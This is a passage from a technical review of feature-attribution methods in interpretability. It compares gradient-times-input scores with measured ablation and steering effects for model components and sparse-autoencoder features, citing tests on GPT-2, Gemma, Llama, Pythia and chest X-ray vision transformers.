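*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found that the accuracy of the estimates varied even less predictably in models that control robots from images and spoken or written commands. The correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.946 in one model, GR00T N1.7, and 0.089 in another, π0.5. For several kinds of input change, the estimates were reasonably good in early layers but increasingly too small in later ones, the opposite of what the argument from depth predicts. Good estimates in one model are therefore weak evidence that the estimates will be good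 in a model with a different architecture.

### What this means for classifiers

Except for those on the robot models, almost all of these tests concern next-token prediction. The model predicts a name in IOI, a fact such as a country in factual completion, and the right form of a verb in subject-verb agreement. In the Greater-Than task, it completes a year that must be later than the one in the prompt. None of the tests uses a separately trained classifier.

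Some interventions on activations come close to classification, because they measure a choice between two answers. Jafari and colleagues use the difference between the logits of the two names, which is the kind of target that works best for a linear classifier. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend this metric because most patching effects are linear and additive in logits. Log-probabilities can saturate, and they do not distinguish a patch that favours the right answer from one that raises the probability of both. But Zhang and Nanda (2024) found little consensus on such choices in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, and Kramár and colleagues used log-probabilities.

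The choice of output seems to affect the error less than the choice of component. For the same last-layer neurons in Pythia-410M, the median error was 33% for a single logit, 39% for a logit difference and 41% for a log-probability.

The error should usually be smaller than in these tests for a classifier with only one or two small layers after the chosen activation, because those layers have no attention and few non-linear steps. Errors of similar size are likely for an activation in the middle of a transformer, since the layers that follow are of the same kinds as in a language model. The results also suggest attributing to features taken after an activation function wherever possible.

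The final normalisation needs particular attention. If the chosen activation comes after it, a linear read-out makes gradient times input exact. If it comes before, the output stays the same when one multiplies the whole activation by a positive number, apart from a tiny constant in the formula. In the terms used earlier for such scaling, $k = 0$, and Euler's theorem gives

$$\sum_i a_i\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial a_i} = 0.$$

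The scores then add up to zero however confident the classifier is. The same holds for concept coefficients that reconstruct the activation perfectly. In the example with the stream $(3, 4)$, the scores are 0.384 and −0.384, while the removal effects are 0.6 and −0.4. A reader would see equal evidence for and against the class, although this balance comes only from the normalisation. Treating the length as a constant gives 0.6 and 0, which is right for the first feature but misses the effect of the second. It is better to place the split after the normalisation, which avoids the problem.

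## Interventions on sparse-autoencoder features

A language model usually has many non-linear layers between a sparse-autoencoder (SAE) feature and the model's output, so the feature's gradient-times-input score only estimates the effect of removing the feature. The two most direct tests of this estimate gave very different results. One found rank correlations of about 0.2 between scores and effects, while the other found that the scores predicted the right sign for more than 90% of ablations. Much of this difference probably arose because the first test scored features by their influence on a separate classifier but measured effects on the language model.

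### From score to intervention

As with any dictionary, an SAE feature's score is its coefficient times the slope of the output along its direction, here added up over the tokens. With $z_{\tau j}$ for the coefficient of feature $j$ at token $\tau$, $d_j$ for its decoder direction and $\nabla_\tau F$ for the gradient of the output with respect to the activation at that token, the score is

$$\phi_j = \sum_\tau z_{\tau j}\,\big(d_j \cdot \nabla_\tau F\big).$$

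If a feature fires at two tokens with strengths 4 and 1, and the slopes there are 0.05 and −0.1, its score is $0.2 - 0.1 = 0.1$. The calculation never differentiates the autoencoder's encoder, so its thresholds do not distort the slope, as Guo and colleagues note.

Ablation tests the score by subtracting $z_{\tau j} d_j$ from the activation at every token, and steering tests it by adding a chosen amount of $d_j$. Both can leave in place the part of the activation that the dictionary misses. How much removing that part harms predictions depends on the model and layer. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) replaced whole activations with their reconstructions in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* and found that this disrupted Llama-3-8B's predictions less at later layers, while the layer made much less difference in GPT-2 Small.

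Two earlier papers did much to establish this line of work. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) scaled sparse autoencoders (SAEs) up to Claude 3 Sonnet. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2025) used attribution patching to find circuits of SAE features, then intervened on those features. Both papers use features to change a model's behaviour, so it matters whether a feature's score predicts the effect of intervening on it.

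### A test on film reviews

Xie and Al-Moubayed studied sentiment in SST-2, a collection of single-sentence film reviews labelled positive or negative. They trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict the label from the SAE coefficients at the last token of each sentence, at layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. The linear probe was right on 76% of validation sentences. The other probe, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with one hidden layer of 32 ReLUs, was right on 74%. It used only the 116 features that had a non-zero weight in the linear probe and fired on at least 5% of sentences.

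They scored each feature by its contribution to the probe's output, using the feature's mean over 100 training sentences as the baseline. They avoided a zero baseline because it would give every inactive feature a score of zero. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and SHAP are mathematically equivalent for the linear probe, but they can differ for the MLP probe.

Xie and Al-Moubayed intervened on GPT-2 itself, steering each of the 116 features at the last token and recording the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful" as the next word. They averaged scores and effects over many sentences and computed rank correlations across the features. A star marks correlations that stay significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

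| Score | Size, linear probe | Direction, linear probe | Size, MLP probe | Direction, MLP probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.256* | −0.054 | 0.197 | −0.031 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.256* | −0.054 | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| SHAP | 0.256* | −0.054 | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Probe weights alone | 0.096 | 0.410* | −0.011 | No sign |

Gradient times input is the only one of the three attribution methods whose correlation is not significant with the MLP probe, but this doesn't show that it is worse. With 116 features, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.09, so a gap of 0.08 could easily be chance. Steering at every token instead of the last one gave scores of 0.195 for gradient times input, 0.210 for SHAP and 0.152 for integrated gradients, none of them significant. Over ten random draws of 20 features each, gradient times input averaged 0.180 and SHAP averaged 0.189.

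The three methods' scores agree better with one another than with the measured effects. With the MLP probe, the rank correlations between the sizes of their scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. Xie and Al-Moubayed rightly warn against treating such agreement as evidence of faithfulness. All three methods describe the same probe, so they could agree perfectly even if the probe were unrelated to how GPT-2 predicts the next word.

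### Why these correlations are hard to interpret

A probe picks up any information in the activations that predicts the label, whether or not the language model uses it. Gradient times input predicts exactly how the linear probe responds to a change in any feature, so the linear approximation cannot explain why the correlation is 0.256 instead of 1. Xie and Al-Moubayed deliberately judged the scores against the language model rather than the probe, which is a reasonable test of whether an explanation of a probe carries over to the model behind it. To test gradient times input itself, one would differentiate the logit difference between "wonderful" and "awful" instead of the probe's output.

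The averaging causes a further problem, which the paper does not discuss. For the linear probe, a feature's averaged score is

$$\Phi_j = w_j\,\big(\bar{x}_j^{\text{eval}} - \bar{x}_j^{\text{base}}\big),$$

where $w_j$ is the probe's weight, $\bar{x}_j^{\text{eval}}$ the feature's mean over the 2,000 evaluated sentences and $\bar{x}_j^{\text{base}}$ its mean over the 100 baseline sentences. Both sets are random samples from the same collection, so the difference between the two means is sampling noise. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 and averages 0.47 over the evaluated sentences. If it averages 0.50 over the baseline sentences, its score is −0.06. If another draw of 100 sentences averages 0.44, the score is +0.06. The sign is close to random even for a feature that always pushes the probe towards "positive".

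Such scores should give a directional correlation near zero, however good the underlying attributions are. The probe weights, which reached 0.410, don't have this problem. They also suit the intervention better, since the slope is the natural estimate for steering. The correlation of 0.256 for size may partly come from activation strength. Features that vary a lot get larger random differences between the two means, and the researchers also steered typically more active features harder. With the MLP probe, the averaged gradient-times-input score is roughly the covariance between a feature's activation and its slope, which doesn't measure contribution either. Averaging the absolute scores would have avoided the cancellation.

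Results for single sentences are better evidence. On 100 sentences, Xie and Al-Moubayed zeroed highly ranked features one at a time and compared the effects with the features' scores for the same sentence. Among features active in the sentence, the mean rank correlation between the linear probe's scores and the effects was 0.202 for size and 0.144 for direction. Gradient times input and SHAP are identical for the linear probe, so these figures apply to both. For SHAP with the MLP probe, the correlations were 0.077 and 0.094.

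The scores measure a feature's activation relative to its mean, while the interventions set it to zero. For example, a feature with a weight of 2, an activation of 0.3 and a mean of 0.5 has a score of $2 \times (0.3 - 0.5) = -0.4$, but setting it to zero lowers the probe's output by 0.6. The score therefore has the wrong sign even for the effect on the probe, without considering the language model. The scores also describe only the last token, while the ablation removes the feature at every token.

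Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that single-sentence scores carry directional information that is lost in averaging. In the linear case, single-sentence scores had an advantage of 0.455 among active features, but most of this came from the averaged scores' correlation of −0.311 rather than from good performance by the single-sentence scores. The signs of the averaged scores depend on which baseline sentences are drawn, so it would help to repeat the comparison with other draws.

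### Inserted and deleted words

In ordinary reviews, nobody knows which features matter, so a low correlation could result from a flaw in either the attribution or the test. Xie and Al-Moubayed therefore built 100 pairs of sentences with a known difference. For deletions, they took sentences with exactly one sentiment word and removed it. For insertions, they appended a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to a sentence without sentiment words.

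The logit difference moved in the expected direction in 77% of deletions and 70% of insertions, so the measurement works but is noisy. The next test measured how well the scores identify the features whose activation had changed, using the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen changed feature scores higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one, and guessing gives 0.5. The scores below come from SHAP, both for single sentences and averaged. The averaged version is identical to gradient times input and integrated gradients.

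| Edit | Score | AUROC | Correlation with ablation effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Single sentence | 0.792 | 0.536 |
| Insertion | Averaged | 0.792 | 0.458 |
| Insertion | Probe weights | 0.610 | 0.167 |
| Deletion | Single sentence | 0.520 | 0.254 |
| Deletion | Averaged | 0.509 | 0.163 |
| Deletion | Probe weights | 0.503 | −0.099 |

The researchers infer that attribution detects the presence of an influence better than its absence. They suggest that the effect of a deletion spreads over many features, each of which changes too little to notice.

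One simpler explanation is that they ablated features in the edited sentence. A feature that fired only because of the deleted word is already at zero there, so zeroing it does nothing, and a method based on current activations has little information to use. Scoring the *original* sentence, which still contains the word, would make the deletion test much more like the insertion test. Position may also matter, because an inserted clause comes right at the end, next to the only token that the scores describe, while a deleted word can be anywhere in the sentence.

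The 0.792 for insertions is also less impressive than it seems, because the averaged scores reached the same value without any information about the particular sentence. A method can therefore do well on this test by ranking generally active features above rarely active ones, which helps because the unchanged features were a random sample. The correlations with ablation effects are more informative, and on these the single-sentence scores did somewhat better than the averaged ones.

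### Scores from the model's own output

Guo and colleagues avoided the probe problem by differentiating the same output they measured, the log-probability of the correct answer. They used four models, each with one SAE at a layer in the middle of the network or a little past it. Their eleven tasks covered factual recall (such as naming a country's capital), indirect object identification, simple arithmetic and a few word puzzles.

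For the main ablation test, they zeroed one feature at a time at every token except the first. They compared three predictions of the change:

- **Gradient times input** for that prompt, with the sign reversed.
- **Average gradient**, which replaces the prompt's own gradient with the mean over similar prompts.
- **A linear probe** that predicts the log-probability from the strength of the feature's direction at the last token.

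The table gives the mean absolute error of each, in standard deviations of the log-probability within a task. The last two columns are for gradient times input.

| Model | Gradient times input | Average gradient | Probe | Right sign | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.026 | 0.054 | 0.329 | 92% | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.097 | 0.115 | 0.216 | 91% | 0.60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.082 | 0.091 | 0.196 | 93% | 0.57 |
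| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.009 | 0.032 | 0.308 | 97% | 0.97 |

These results are much better than those for SST-2, even though many non-linear layers follow the features in both cases. They are the best available evidence that gradient times input is useful for SAE features well before the last layer. The sign of the attribution is its most reliable part. The correlations for the two Gemma models are only moderate, perhaps because the gradient gives poor estimates of a few large effects, as Zhang and Wang found for attention heads.

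Some of the figures overstate how well the method works. If a feature doesn't fire on a prompt, the predicted and true effects are both exactly zero, which lowers the mean error without testing the method. The sign percentages exclude these cases. The probe is also a weak baseline. It got the sign right in only 17% to 35% of cases, worse than chance, because it predicts no change for any feature that doesn't fire at the last token, and the researchers count that as a wrong sign. They did not include integrated gradients, so the test doesn't show whether a path method would do better on the Gemma models.

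Steering features shows how large a change the linear estimate can predict accurately. The researchers first moved features by a quarter of their typical variation. The plain gradient had the right sign for all 380 combinations of feature and task, and the median ratio of actual to predicted response was between 1.000 and 1.001. Steps this small change the answer's probability by a median of less than 0.1%, so the result mainly confirms that the code computes derivatives correctly.

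To test the gradient more rigorously, Guo and colleagues took larger steps, pushing another set of features by each feature's highest observed activation. The gradient still had the right sign for 95% to 98% of them, but it was off by more than half its own size for 4% to 24%, depending on the model. At five times that step, it was off by that much for 65% to 74%. These errors matter because people often steer models with strong interventions. Li's *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) cites *Scaling Monosemanticity* as an example.

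### What natural prompts cannot reveal

Many researchers choose SAE features without gradients. They look for features whose activation correlates with a behaviour across ordinary prompts, then steer or remove them. Guo and colleagues prove that data from ordinary prompts generally cannot determine what steering or removing a feature will do.

Suppose two features have the same value on every natural prompt. In one model the output equals the first feature, and in another it equals the second. Both models have the same activations and outputs on these prompts, so no correlation, significance test or probe can distinguish them. But raising the first feature by one unit raises the output by one in the first model and leaves it unchanged in the second.

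In the general statement, $V$ is the set of directions that one can build from differences between the activations of natural prompts, and $\bar{u}$ is the average edit that an intervention makes. Let $\zeta$ be any vector at right angles to $V$, and let $x_1$ be one of the natural activations. Define

$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta \cdot (x - x_1).$$

For every natural activation $x$, the difference $x - x_1$ lies in $V$, so the added term is zero and $F_\zeta$ agrees with $F$ on all the data. But its gradient is that of $F$ plus $\zeta$, so the average first-order effect of the edit changes by $\bar{u} \cdot \zeta$. If $\bar{u}$ does not lie in $V$, one can choose $\zeta$ to give this effect any value. The effect of the full, finite edit shifts by the same amount.

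The result assumes that the set of models under consideration allows adding any such linear term, so it concerns what the data alone can establish. For one known network, the gradient is available and determines the first-order effect. The result is therefore, if anything, an argument for using gradient times input, though it doesn't guarantee that a first-order effect is close to the effect of a large edit.

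The edit must also leave $V$. Guo and colleagues report that nearly 100% of the typical steering edit lay outside $V$ in their experiments. But they compared prompts only within groups that shared a task, an answer and a length, and no group had more than eleven prompts. Eleven points span at most ten dimensions, while the activations have hundreds or thousands of entries per token, so almost any edit would fall outside $V$. With a large and varied collection of prompts, $V$ could cover much more of the space, and Guo and colleagues make no claim about that case.

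A second theorem explains why a linear probe's prediction differs from the first-order effect. With $\rho$ for the probe's prediction and $\alpha$ for the effect, the gap splits exactly into three parts:

$$\rho - \alpha = s + c - e.$$

The term $s$ compares the slope that the probe fits across prompts with the model's average local slope, and it is zero if the output is linear. The term $c$ arises because other parts of the activation move together with the feature in natural data, but not when someone edits the feature alone. In the twin-feature example, if the output depends only on the second feature, a probe on the first predicts a change of 1 when the true change is 0, and $c$ accounts for the whole gap. The term $e$ is the covariance between the size of the edit and the slope. It is zero for steering by a fixed amount, but not for ablation, which removes more from prompts where the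 feature is stronger.

The covariance also matters when averaging gradient times input over prompts. Suppose a feature has a strength of 10 on one prompt in ten and zero on the rest, and the slope is 0.5 on the prompt where it is active and −0.1 on the others. The average of the products is 0.5, but the product of the averages is $1 \times (-0.04) = -0.04$, which has the wrong sign. In the ablation data, the covariance was larger than the product of the averages for 17% to 52% of the combinations of feature and task, depending on the model. It is therefore better to multiply on each prompt before averaging. The table above confirms this, since gradient times input has a lower error than the average gradient in all four models.

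### Choosing features to steer or remove

Ranking features by gradient instead of correlation changes which ones a researcher would pick. Guo and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", for which Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. FDFI, an importance method that uses only activations and outputs, ranked one feature first out of 39. Removing that feature raised the probability only to 0.353, while removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, even though the edit to the activation was only a quarter as large. The gradient-based predictions for the two changes, 0.012 and 0.224 standard deviations, were close to the actual values of 0.015 and 0.201. The example is not independent evidence, because the researchers selected only cases in which gradient-based selection had the larger effect.

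The broader comparison covers 28 combinations of model and task. A method succeeds on a combination if the candidate it ranks first has the largest steering response per unit. Picking at random would succeed in about 3 of the 28.

| Size of the steering step | Gradient | Probe coefficient | FDFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 28 of 28 | 2 | 4 |
| Highest observed activation | 16 | 1 | 3 |
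| Five times that | 5 | 3 | 2 |

At the strongest setting, the gradient is hardly better than chance. A researcher who plans to steer that strongly could use it to make a shortlist, but should then run the actual intervention on each candidate.

Guo and colleagues also selected sets of up to ten features and zeroed each set on prompts they had not used for the selection. The sets chosen by gradient times input had larger average effects than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients in all 28 cases. They had larger effects than the sets chosen by FDFI in 23 cases, but smaller effects on average on Gemma-2-2B, and the overall advantage could be due to the choice of tasks.

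The comparison somewhat favours the gradient. The researchers chose its feature sets to maximise the size of the summed predicted effect, so the features in a set tend to push in the same direction. The other methods choose features by the size of a score and ignore its sign, so the effects within a set can partly cancel. A fairer comparison would let each method use the signs of its scores. A larger effect also isn't necessarily better, because someone who wants to remove a behaviour may prefer a feature that affects only that behaviour to the one that changes the answer's probability the most.

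### Effects on the next layer's features

Researchers also want to know how one SAE feature affects features at later layers, because this would give them a circuit they can read. An attribution graph estimates these effects with gradients. For every pair of features, it contains the derivative of the later feature's encoder score with respect to the earlier feature's coefficient. Multiplying this derivative by the earlier coefficient gives gradient times input, with the later feature's encoder score as the output instead of a probability or logit.

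Li shows that this often fails for TopK autoencoders. A TopK autoencoder gives every feature a score, keeps the $k$ highest positive scores as coefficients and sets the rest to zero. The public TopK autoencoders for Pythia-70M keep 16 of 32,768 features at each token. The attribution graph assumes that an intervention does not change which features are selected, so it predicts no change for a feature that was not already selected.

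Suppose $k = 2$ and three features have scores of 5, 3 and 2.9, so the autoencoder selects the first two. Zeroing a feature at the previous layer lowers the second score by 0.2, and the graph predicts that the second coefficient falls from 3 to 2.8. But the third feature now outscores the second and is selected instead, so the second coefficient falls to 0 and the third rises from 0 to 2.9. The graph misses almost all of this change, although it estimated the second score exactly.

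Across five public pairs of TopK autoencoders at neighbouring layers, zeroing one feature changed which features the next layer's autoencoder selected in 74% to 89% of cases. When the selection changed, the features that entered or left it accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in the coefficients. Weakening a feature by 10% changed the selection in 19% to 25% of cases.

Li's remedy, the margin graph, adds the predicted change to every feature's score and then selects the top $k$ again. It is exact if the layers in between respond linearly to the intervention. The table gives the median error in the predicted coefficient changes, relative to the size of the true change, for the ordinary graph and then the margin graph. Predicting no change would give an error of 1.

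| Autoencoders | Feature zeroed | Feature halved | Feature weakened by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4 | 0.739, 0.121 | 0.702, 0.042 | 0.017, 0.010 |
| TopK, Pythia-160M, layers 6 and 7 | 0.774, 0.032 | 0.759, 0.016 | 0.007, 0.005 |
| ReLU, Pythia-70M (deduplicated), layers 3 and 4 | 0.075, 0.022 | 0.027, 0.011 | 0.003, 0.002 |

The ReLU autoencoder keeps every feature with a positive score, so a feature that crosses zero starts from a small coefficient instead of jumping. With this autoencoder, the ordinary graph has an error of only 7.5%. Most of the error with TopK therefore comes from its selection rule rather than the language model's non-linearity.

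Better predictions of the coefficients did not lead to better predictions of the model's output. Li tested this on a subject-verb agreement task, using one pair of autoencoders in Pythia-70M. He inserted each graph's predicted coefficients into the model and compared the resulting change in the logit difference between the two verb forms with the change the intervention itself caused. The mean error was 0.285 for the margin graph and 0.146 for the ordinary graph. Predicting no change gave an error of 0.237, lower than the margin graph's.

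This happens because the autoencoder misses part of the activation. When one feature replaces another, the decoded activation jumps, but the model's actual activation hardly moves, because the missing part changes to offset the jump. At the median, the decoded change from entering and leaving features was 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the model's whole activation change. Li's test inserted the new coefficients but kept the old missing part, so nothing cancelled the jump.

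None of this undermines the scores in the tests by Guo and colleagues, because their gradient runs through the language model's own layers, with no later autoencoder between the feature and the answer. The problem arises when later features are treated as intermediate steps. In one of Li's tests, a prediction that passed through the coefficients of a middle layer had an error of 0.884 at the next layer, or 0.999 with the margin graph. A single derivative through both blocks of the model had an error of 0.053. Taking a single derivative through the model, and using the autoencoder only at the two ends, is therefore the better way to estimate a feature's effect several layers later.

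The margin graph is also of limited use as a shortcut. For 48 interventions at one token, rerunning the layers took 2.93 milliseconds on a GPU, while the margin graph took 10.3. The margin graph is also less accurate when many features are removed together. With all 16 selected features removed from the layer-3 autoencoder in Pythia-70M, its error was 0.670, slightly above the ordinary graph's 0.631. Integrated gradients followed by a new selection kept the error at or below 0.124, using five derivative calculations per set of features.

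The cutoff also makes graphs depend on the training run of the autoencoder. Li trained several autoencoders that differed only in their random starting point, then expressed the graph from one using the features of another. Using all of the second autoencoder's features recovered 85% of the graph's squared size, but using only the selected ones recovered 47%. Most of the lost part lay on features slightly below the cutoff. Two published graphs can therefore look different even when the underlying connections are similar.

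### An application to medical images

SAE scores have also been used in vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat them much like text tokens. *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Šula, 2026) uses these scores to improve TransMM, a method that combines a transformer's attention weights with their gradients to show which patches matter. Šula computes activation times gradient for every SAE feature at every patch, combines the results into one factor per patch, and uses these factors to strengthen or weaken the attention maps.

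The tests covered chest X-rays, endoscopy images and natural photographs, with two kinds of vision transformer. Compared with plain TransMM, the combined method scored 10.5% to 34.8% better on SaCo, 9.7% to 43.0% better on Faithfulness Correlation and 1.8% to 10.8% better on Pixel Flipping. The improvement was statistically significant on all three metrics for one dataset and on two of the three for the others. Šula also tried the activations and the gradients separately and found that neither was enough alone, which supports multiplying them.

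However, all three metrics evaluate the final map over patches. The factor for a patch combines the scores of all its features, so errors in individual features can cancel before they reach the map. A doctor could reasonably take the results as a sign that the highlighted regions are more reliable, but the results don't show that a particular feature, such as one that responds to fluid in the lungs, caused the diagnosis. Testing that would require zeroing the feature and checking whether the diagnosis changes as its score predicts.
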